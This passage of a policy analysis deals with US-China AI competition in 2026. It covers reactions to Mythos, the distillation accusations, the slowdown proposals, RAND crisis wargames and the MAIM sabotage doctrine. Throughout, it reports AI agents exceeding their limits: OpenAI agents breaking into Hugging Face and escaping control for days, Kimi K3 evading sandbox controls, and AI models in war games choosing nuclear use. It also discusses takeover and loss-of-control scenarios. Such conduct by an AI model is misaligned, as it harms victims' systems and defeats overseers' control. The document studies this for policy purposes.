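Zhou Hongyi, the co-founder of Qihoo 360 who later wrote about the Hugging Face attack, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon", according to IT168's *周鸿祎ISC宣布打造中国版Mythos，360联手信创巨头发起“磐石之盾”安全协作计划* (2026). He warned of a second period of "one-way transparency". In the first, by his account, foreign hackers had spent years inside Chinese networks undetected. In the second, he said, foreign AI systems could find weaknesses in Chinese software faster than Chinese experts could. Zhou concluded that China needed its own Mythos and announced the "Rock Shield" plan, under which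 his company would share its AI security tools with Chinese makers of chips, operating systems and databases.

He also claimed that his company's flaw-finding agent already matched Mythos. The agent had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, but these totals don't show how the two compare, and Zhou had a product to promote. His worry was reasonable, though, because nobody in Glasswing was responsible for China's own operating systems and databases, even if Chinese users would benefit when its members repaired programs used worldwide. A general release of Mythos would have let Chinese companies check those systems, but it would also have given criminals the same tool.

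Some Chinese reactions were less alarmed. In April, the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) described Mythos as both a source of pressure and an opportunity for China's security industry. In Hong Kong, Zhang (2026) described the spread of such abilities as a danger to every country in *The global AI threat has arrived* and called for diplomacy between the United States and China.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was the most senior Chinese official to take up the issue. On September 13, four days before his ministry published its article on the German wiki, he named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), Chen wrote that the two models marked a point at which AI was making it much easier to find flaws and develop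 malware, with serious risks for China's critical infrastructure. He gave no example of an attack. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China or discuss China's own use of AI for hacking.

Hacking was the second of Chen's six risks. The others were political subversion, leaks of secrets, foreign monopoly over the technology, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. He included export blacklists and "closed-source ecosystems" under monopoly, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. Chen was mostly worried about what hostile people would do with AI, while other Chinese officials have paid more attention to AI escaping human control. The Cyberspace Administration's safety framework has covered that possibility since 2024, NDTV reported, and a new version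 released the day after Chen's article treats it as a core risk.

Neither Mythos nor GPT-5.5-Cyber was on general sale, so Chen probably relied largely on what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about them. The companies had disclosed a dangerous ability in order to explain their caution, and a Chinese minister used the disclosure as evidence of an American threat. Zhou's campaign for a Chinese Mythos is an example of a problem described in the race models, in which news of a rival's capability encourages the side that is behind to catch up.

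### What happened to openness

In September 2025, before it published the espionage report, Anthropic changed its terms of service to make its models harder to reach from China and other places where it already prohibited sales. The report gave the company a further reason to keep that change. Chinese officials also discourage the use of American models. Chen complained that Chinese users were feeding sensitive information into foreign AI products. SecureWorld describes the resellers in the distillation case as a way around both countries' controls. These controls leave Chinese researchers with few legitimate ways to test the strongest American models for safety failures.

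The dispute has also given American companies a reason to hide their models' written reasoning, because Chinese firms can use it to teach their own models how to solve problems. The same text can reveal why an agent misbehaved. Companies were already hiding much of this reasoning, and the agencies accused DeepSeek of tricking models into revealing it. In the clearest known case where such limits hindered safety work, OpenAI restricted quotations from its agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face investigation, though it did not single out Chinese firms as the reason.

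The September advisory recommends that companies go further by giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers, for instance with less detailed reasoning, without telling them. It also recommends informing safety researchers of any such change, but a company can only inform researchers it recognizes. A Chinese safety team that used a reseller to get access would look much like a distiller, and might publish test results without knowing that the company had altered the answers. Ordinary heavy users could also get worse answers without knowing it. These are predictions, because it isn't publicly known how many companies have followed the advice.

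American officials threatened sanctions in July, and China threatened to retaliate. The September advisory imposed none, but The Next Web observed that governments tend to issue such documents shortly before they discuss sanctions. Even a threat could make Chinese developers more secretive. The agencies used DeepSeek's own technical paper to argue that the company's $5.6 million training cost was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. A developer that reads this may decide to publish less. It would have even more reason to resist an outside investigation of a safety failure, since thorough investigators would examine the training data for causes. If the data included answers from Claude, they would also find evidence to support American sanctions. So far, no Chinese developer has publicly given the accusations as its reason for not disclosing a safety failure.

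There is little evidence that researchers have stopped meeting. In February 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy held talks in Munich on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Leading Chinese and Western scientists met in London from April 17 to 19 and signed a joint statement on AI-enabled attacks, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories warned that within a year people with limited skills might be able to carry out some attacks that previously required a state. Both meetings took place after Anthropic's espionage report but before the White House memo of April 23, so they are not evidence of whether the later accusations have reduced such contacts.

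### Accusing and negotiating at the same time

The United States and China kept talking about AI in 2026 despite the accusations between them. Each round of accusations came shortly before or after a diplomatic contact.

| Period (2026) | Accusations | Contacts |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | White House memo on distillation | Trump and Xi discuss an official AI dialogue in Beijing |
| July | US charge against Moonshot and talk of sanctions | China's Commerce Ministry asks for more dialogue on AI |
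| September | US advisory naming six firms, and Chen's article | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent meets Vice-Premier He Lifeng on September 20, days before a summit between Trump and Xi |

The accusations have not prevented all cooperation. At the September 20 meeting, the two sides committed to further talks on AI safety, and Washington proposed its alert system for AI incidents. But the accusations may have delayed cooperation. The two leaders discussed an AI dialogue in May but did not formalize it then, and the dispute over distillation grew worse before the September meeting. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether they would have moved faster without the dispute.

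Accusations may also limit what the two sides are willing to discuss. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, read Chen's article as a signal before the talks that Beijing would not give up control over data or political security for an international safety agreement, according to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*. Lim and Kok reported that George Chen of The Asia Group thought the two sides could discuss distillation in later meetings, after building some trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that a notification system could start without strategic trust, because it was based on vulnerabilities both countries shared.

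The accusations of 2026 were also relatively easy to keep separate from safety talks. They concerned copying and the potential for hacking, so neither government had to admit that one of its country's AI systems had got out of control. An accusation about an incident the two governments were discussing would be harder to set aside. Companies hold most of the information about safety failures, and they can become more secretive even while diplomats keep meeting.

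## Calls to slow down, and the argument that China would not

The agent break-ins of summer 2026 also changed the American debate over how fast to build AI. Between July and November, employees and chief executives of the leading companies called for slower development, or at least for the means to slow it. President Trump and others replied that China would use the time to catch up.

### The proposals, from July to November

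On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By the next day, it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

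*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints the letter in full. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They feared that companies were close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company "and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

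The letter doesn't mention the break-in, so the timing may be partly coincidence. The break-in more clearly affected OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He added that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

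On September 12 Amodei went further and called for slower development now in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

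Amodei thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
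2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too.

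Fuller disclosure probably helped the idea to spread, since OpenAI's first announcement alone had not changed the mood. The writer Jasmine Sun recalled on the ChinaTalk podcast's *ModelTalk* that the Hugging Face attack was on people's radar in mid-August but "wasn't huge yet". She thought the mood changed after the late-August reports showed the attack was worse than people had believed, and after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly warned about the technology.

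On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made a more specific proposal. It outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on self-improvement and a way to slow the whole frontier. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. To limit self-improvement, Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own.

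He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no incident had prompted the delay.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Choosing a measure would be hard, and Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, had already argued on ModelTalk in September that nobody can measure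 the frontier. An agreement among American companies would also leave Chinese developers free to pass any limit unless they joined.

### The argument from rivalry

Amodei himself thinks China limits how far the United States can slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the two reasons he gave in September for fearing a Chinese lead. One was that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. The other was that if those projects succeeded anyway, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concluded that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

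Amodei's fear rests on how powerful he expects AI to be. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview from early 2025, he compared very powerful AI to a new country of ten million people, each a Nobel-level expert in every field. Such a workforce could speed up science, control swarms of drones and analyze intelligence. If he is right, even a short period in second place could be hard to recover from.

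This argument is a serious one, because a system that escapes human control could harm people in every country, wherever its developer is. If only the more careful side stops, the world faces the same danger without the developers most likely to prevent it. On this view, a large lead improves safety by giving the leader time to be careful, as in the basic race model. Amodei therefore combines his call for a slowdown with support for chip export controls, better protection against the theft of models and curbs on distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

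Trump accepted the premise about China but rejected the slowdown. When asked on September 13 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details, and said that winning would help address the risks, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wanted "some guardrails" but did not want the country to lose its edge.

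The next day Trump added that Washington already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. *Trump* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, connected this to the administration's decision in June to block foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The government can control who uses a model this way, but that does not give a company more time to find out whether its agents will stay in their sandbox.

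Trump's claim that winning would reduce the risks is the weakest part of his case. A country that wins the race can decide how to use its system only if it can control it. In July, OpenAI had the strongest kind of model in the world and still lost control of about 700 agents for several days.

### How large the lead is

If democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, the size of their lead limits how much extra time they can spend on safety work. Amodei said the lead was rarely more than six to 12 months, which fits Epoch AI's average of seven months. But he hoped to gain "an extra year or two". By his own rule, the United States could not slow down for that long without some restraint from China, so the third step of his plan is more important than its place at the end suggests.

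The American advantage in computing power looks much bigger. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but ChinaTalk's broader estimate also shows a large American lead, with American companies having about 16 times the computing power of Chinese labs.

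Chinese models are closer to American ones than these figures suggest. In July, Axios described the results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as frontier-level. The British and American government testers found it clearly behind the best American models at hacking, but the American lead in results was far smaller than the sixteenfold lead in hardware.

If American companies slowed down, China could catch up with their existing models, but the delay would not give it more chips. As long as the export controls worked, American companies would still have the hardware to speed up again if Chinese developers came too close. A careful delay is therefore less risky than it would be if the American lead were only a few months' head start.

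Accusations by American officials also weaken the argument that a delay would give China the lead. In September three US agencies alleged that distilling American models was the core of six Chinese firms' strategy. If so, slowing American frontier development would slow those firms too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. China's Commerce Ministry denies that Chinese companies depend on copying. If the ministry is right, an American delay would be more likely to help China catch up.

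The effect has limits, because Chinese companies could still distill existing American models, and they do plenty of their own research. They would probably close part of the gap and then find the rest harder to close.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that the argument depends heavily on the word "lead", which is too vague. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones. To dominate anyone with drones, China would need minerals, components, engineers and trained military units as well as a good model. He asks for a specific gap that one side could exploit, such as an ability to attack weapons systems in ways the other side could neither detect nor repair. He also points out that an overwhelming American lead might make conflict more likely, because Beijing might think its chance to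 act was running out.

His criticism works best against claims about rankings and less well against Amodei's expectation of AI that speeds up research in every field, since such AI could help a country with the factories and minerals too. But nobody has shown how many months ahead a country would have to be to gain such an advantage.

### What a delay costs

Amodei described a six-week delay as substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought it would hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that their model's median estimate of the effect is two to three days, which they consider slightly too low.

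The group models "takeoff", the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. It simulates AI research progress with and without a given restriction, and compares the dates on which AI reaches certain levels of ability. To simulate Anthropic's delay, the forecasters postponed one pretraining run by six weeks but let the company's other research continue. That probably explains why so little of the delay remains at the end. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving methods and existing models while they wait, then apply what they learned to the later run.

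Waiting periods have a larger effect because they slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Lifland gives these median estimates:

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

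The figures for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. He also stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Gould and Bostock say the delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Since both sets of figures come from the same forecasting model, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

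Even so, the estimates help separate small delays from large ones. Two or three days is less than 2 percent of a six-month lead, so anyone who opposes Anthropic's delay because of China has to explain why so little time would matter. A delay of 126 days would use up about two thirds of a six-month lead, or a third of a 12-month one, if Chinese companies were not delayed at all. The rivalry argument is therefore weak against what Anthropic has done so far, but much stronger against the slowdown Amodei says he wants.

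Lifland's group wants more than either. It thinks making the risk very small will take many years of work, far longer than the American lead allows, so it considers a deal with China probably essential. It recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the group thinks American companies should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. In July the group had published a plan for the two countries to pause together for a couple of years, which Semafor's *View* compared to a fairy tale because it requires leaders to set aside politics and greed.

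A pause can reassure a rival only if the rival can verify it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original November date and the delay. The post still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned the delay in its share prospectus of October 26, where false statements carry legal risk. Beijing has less reason to take the company's word, particularly as Anthropic released new models in September and November. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates to an American audience, but nobody has yet arranged for Chinese officials to hear from evaluators they trust.

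The delay also does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

### What Beijing has said about losing control

Chinese officials have written for some time about the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, though Amodei's warning assumes that Chinese developers would run them. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the main documents.

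- In September 2024 a safety framework issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China stated that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The drafters could not rule out that it would compete with humans for control.
- The version of September 2025 added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before doing these things. It also made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.
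- In May 2026 the regulator issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over what an agent decides.

The 2024 framework came out almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so Beijing did not invent the concern to embarrass an American company. President Xi Jinping raised it in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where he said AI should "always remain under human control". He repeated the point at the White House in September.

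Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, also published a commentary on AI safety before that summit. ChinaTalk called it a "bombshell" and read it as an attempt to set the tone for the meeting. A commentary timed for a summit may reflect real worry among Chinese leaders, but it can also strengthen their negotiating position.

None of the three documents commits China to developing AI more slowly. Beijing has also objected to rules that might keep it behind. The Global Times attacked Amodei's September essay as a Cold War tactic, and called his plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", in a passage that Alberto quotes. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants to maintain the export controls even while the United States seeks an agreement with China, and wants democracies to slow down only as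 far as their lead allows. To Beijing, this can look like an offer to preserve the American lead.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China will take meaningful action only when it sees AI safety as a domestic priority. He compares the present situation to Chinese climate policy a decade ago. ChinaTalk agrees that Beijing expects the danger to reach China eventually but does not yet feel any urgency. If Chan is right, an accident in China would do more to change policy than American warnings would. Chinese developers have disclosed few serious failures, which may make loss of control look like an American problem.

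The documents are compatible with Chan's view, because officials can take a future danger seriously enough to plan for it without being ready to give up growth or accept second place. Many people in Washington also worried about AI but still refused to slow down.

Nobody has tested whether China would refuse a fair offer to slow down, because the American government has not made one. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position as well. If he described China's position correctly, neither government wanted a slowdown. But after the American president had ruled one out, a Chinese leader had no reason to propose it and appear weak. The summit produced an agreement on reporting incidents, which does not require either side to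 slow down.

### The lessons each side draws from failures

Amodei treats the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow the whole industry, and writes that every company should act as if it had happened to them. But he treats the risk of similar failures in China as a reason for American companies to stay ahead. That argument depends on American companies being more careful. The evidence from 2026 does not establish that, since the known break-ins into real organizations involved American models, including Anthropic's own. It does not show that Chinese companies are more careful either, because outsiders know little about their internal tests.

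RedState quotes a September 9 post in which Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. A company without a plan may still be safer than its rivals, but being ahead of them improves safety only if it uses the extra time to develop one.

Chinese commentators had likewise used OpenAI's failure both to praise open Chinese models and to call for cooperation. In Washington, Kimi K3's behavior in Frontier's sandbox came up mainly in the debate about restricting Chinese models, though it could also have been evidence that developers everywhere face the same problem. Reuters was an exception. In its report on China's safety rules, it treated the case as a sign that Chinese models could evade controls just as American ones had.

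Countries outside the contest have little say in which lesson prevails, but they have reason to prefer the shared one, since agents from either power could break into their systems. Writing from New Delhi, Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race, other countries will lose influence over rules they will have to live with.

Trump drew a third lesson, that talking about the danger helps China. In his post of September 14 he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that made only China happy, and at the end he warned "Traitors, and Leakers". He did not say whom he meant. But the post came five days after Hubinger's and in the same month as Coxon's warning, and an employee who knew of an unreported failure could easily have thought it was aimed at them. When a president treats alarm about AI as helping China, an employee who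 speaks up risks looking disloyal as well as losing a job.

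## Crisis exercises and the proposal to sabotage a rival's project

So far, AI agents that broke out of tests have copied code, read private files and filled strangers' websites with messages. As far as the public record shows, nobody has died. Many people in the industry expect something worse. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would follow a catastrophe. They think the likeliest kind is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. (OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.)

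In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in already followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. In his view, the main differences were that the agents had no ambition to take over and did not see humans as obstacles. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

A government facing a disaster of this kind would first want to know whether a rival state had attacked it or had lost control of an AI system. No such crisis has happened, so most of the evidence about what officials would do comes from exercises.

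### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The research organization RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". In 2025 it ran one scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times with 50 players in total. They played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the players and their decisions in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Seventeen players were current or former US government officials, seven of them from the most senior level. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

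Each two-hour session had two rounds. In the first, players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories, without communicating with anyone.

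All four groups spent part of the first round discussing who was to blame, because their preferred response depended on it.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond forcefully enough to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
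| An uncontrolled AI agent | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

Players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China near Taiwan while asking for its close help. They looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. But they also said they would lean toward stronger and more preventive action if they could not tell whether more attacks were coming.

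After the second round, players in every group said that cooperation with China would be vital and that a back channel for this kind of emergency should be set up in advance. They also wanted ways to trace an agent to its owner and to tell whether an attack was deliberate.

The scenario made their task easier than a real crisis would, because they received a reliable answer after a week. A real government might still be arguing about the evidence by then, and China would also have to accept the answer before it could help.

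### Other exercises

Another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, had a less convenient ending. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarizes the six sessions RAND held in 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an advanced AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. American spies start losing access to Chinese networks they have long been able to enter. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone networks, as well as Taiwan. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't rule out a third party or an AI system that its Chinese operators can no longer control.

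Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They were willing to take this risk without reliable intelligence about the Chinese system or knowledge of how far comparable American models had progressed.

In this story, the first sign of danger was that China had repaired its own computers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing did something similar for American and allied software, and Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360 responded by calling for a Chinese Mythos. In both cases, people on the other side saw better defense as a threat.

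The US Congress held its own war game in 2026, about what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Claude Mythos. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, an AI agent simulated attacks on American railways, ports and utilities during a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan. Members had to guess whether Beijing planned an invasion. The published accounts do not include a runaway AI system among the possible attackers. Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the exercise, concluded that the United States must now "gain a decisive American lead in the AI race". Lawmakers get no practice at considering an accident if they are told in advance who the attacker is.

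*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet ministers whose government had funded a national AI company. Criminals were now using the company's model for cyberattacks, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise it. The officials could not independently assess the model, so they had to rely on what the developer chose to share. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards appeared, and the government lost even the leverage it had over its own company. The officials debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries.

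An older series of games, Intelligence Rising, suggests that some of these problems are not unique to RAND's scripts. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that races tended to destabilize the simulated world, that companies' interests were hard to align with their governments' and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

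### What such games can show

An exercise can reveal that officials lack a plan or a piece of information, but it is a poor way to estimate how often they would choose war. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes war games in which AI models played two nuclear powers in a border dispute. The models twice avoided war, but when the organizers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, it used nuclear weapons. The organizers ran each version only a few times, so they could not be sure that the instruction caused the change. They warn that small samples and uncontrolled conditions are normal in war games.

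RAND's exercises have the same weakness. The organizers made small changes to Robot Insurgency between sessions and chose a scenario that emphasized loss of control. All the players in Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise represented the American government, so neither exercise tested how Chinese leaders would respond to an offer of help or an act of sabotage. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a newer game, Breakwater, about when either country would attack the other's AI industry to slow it down.

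The finding about attribution is better supported than most. One Robot Insurgency group consisted entirely of current and former officials, and another had 11 analysts among its 12 players. Both kinds of group got stuck on who was responsible.

### Telling an accident from an attack

That question was hard to answer even in the Hugging Face case, where both companies were American and wanted to find out what had happened. It took days to identify the agents and weeks to establish their motive.

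A victim's records mostly show what an intruder did. To learn whether somebody ordered the intrusion, investigators need the developer's instructions to the agents and the agents' written reasoning, which are on the developer's computers. In a crisis between the United States and China, the victim would have to ask the main suspect for this evidence and then decide whether it was genuine.

The nationality of the model used in an attack is not much help either in telling whether a government was involved. Ya Libnan describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organizations in which a hacker from China allegedly used DeepSeek and other Chinese models to steal customers' data, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. This could have happened without the involvement of the Chinese or American government.

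Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* warns that other states may mistake a technical failure for an act by a country's armed forces and retaliate. A state that had ordered an attack could also claim that its AI system had escaped, and others might believe it. Damage to the suspect's own networks, a quick shutdown and an early warning to other countries would all suggest an accident. But an attacker could stage all three, so they would persuade a rival only if it also had records it could check.

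### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The players who wanted to sabotage China's system in Cyber Surprise were improvising. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes making the threat of sabotage a deliberate policy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

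Hendrycks and colleagues start from the threat that a race to superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, poses to rival states. The leading state could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Other states therefore have reason to disable the project before it is finished. A government that expects this will not start such a project, or will hold back enough to reassure its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists and needs only a shared understanding, not a treaty, though they want states to take steps to keep it stable.

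The threat has to work at four stages.

1. **Seeing the project.** A state must know what its rival is building. The paper relies first on spying, then on inspections that a state could demand in return for leaving a project alone. It suggests that AI inspectors might one day check a site and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing secrets.
2. **Judging it.** The state must separate a dangerous project from data centers that merely run consumer services. What worries Hendrycks and colleagues most is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. They think that losing control would be the likely result if people started this at full speed with today's safeguards.
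3. **Acting.** The possible actions form a ladder from spying, through hidden sabotage and open cyberattacks, to physical attacks and wider hostilities. The paper considers physical attacks on data centers probably unnecessary.
4. **Stopping there.** States should explain the ladder to each other beforehand so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They should also build large data centers away from cities, and keep advanced chips from terrorists and reckless governments.

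Under MAIM, states threaten to respond to a rival's research, whereas in nuclear deterrence they mainly threaten to respond to an attack. Research is harder to observe than an attack and can have innocent explanations, and most of the objections to MAIM follow from this difference.

### The objections and the paper's answers

The players in Cyber Surprise had too little information to judge China's system, or even their own country's. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on most AI companies is easy, and that inspections could fill the gaps. They may be right about spying in 2025, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that this could change. If frontier projects became very resistant to hidden sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a standoff based on that threat would be dangerously unstable.

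The paper argues that no company can realistically protect itself against the most capable states, and that trying would take years and drive away foreign researchers, many of them Chinese. It therefore recommends enough security to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, and formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centers. This advice conflicts with what American companies such as Anthropic are doing to protect their models. It also seems very unlikely that the American or Chinese government would ask its leading developers to stay vulnerable to the other side.

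Another difficulty is that the ladder ranks the possible responses but has no red lines to establish which development should trigger which response. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have no final solution. Companies are automating AI research gradually, so there may never be a clear moment when a project becomes fully autonomous. One government could believe its project was still well below the line while a rival government believed the project had crossed it.

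Attribution is also a problem for the saboteur's target. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage easier to disguise. Disguise spares the saboteur a diplomatic quarrel, but a government that thinks it has suffered an ordinary fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve. And a developer whose training run fails by chance may suspect foreign sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to act to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. This helps when sabotage is open, but it could make matters worse when sabotage is hidden, because governments would have reason to suspect a rival after every unexplained breakdown.

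The most worrying objection is that the policy rewards whoever strikes first. Root models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting against the other, no matter what the other does. Both economies would grow fastest if neither sabotaged the other, but in a single round both choose sabotage. The danger grows when he adds the possibility of a preemptive strike. Mazarr raises a similar worry in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, noting that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

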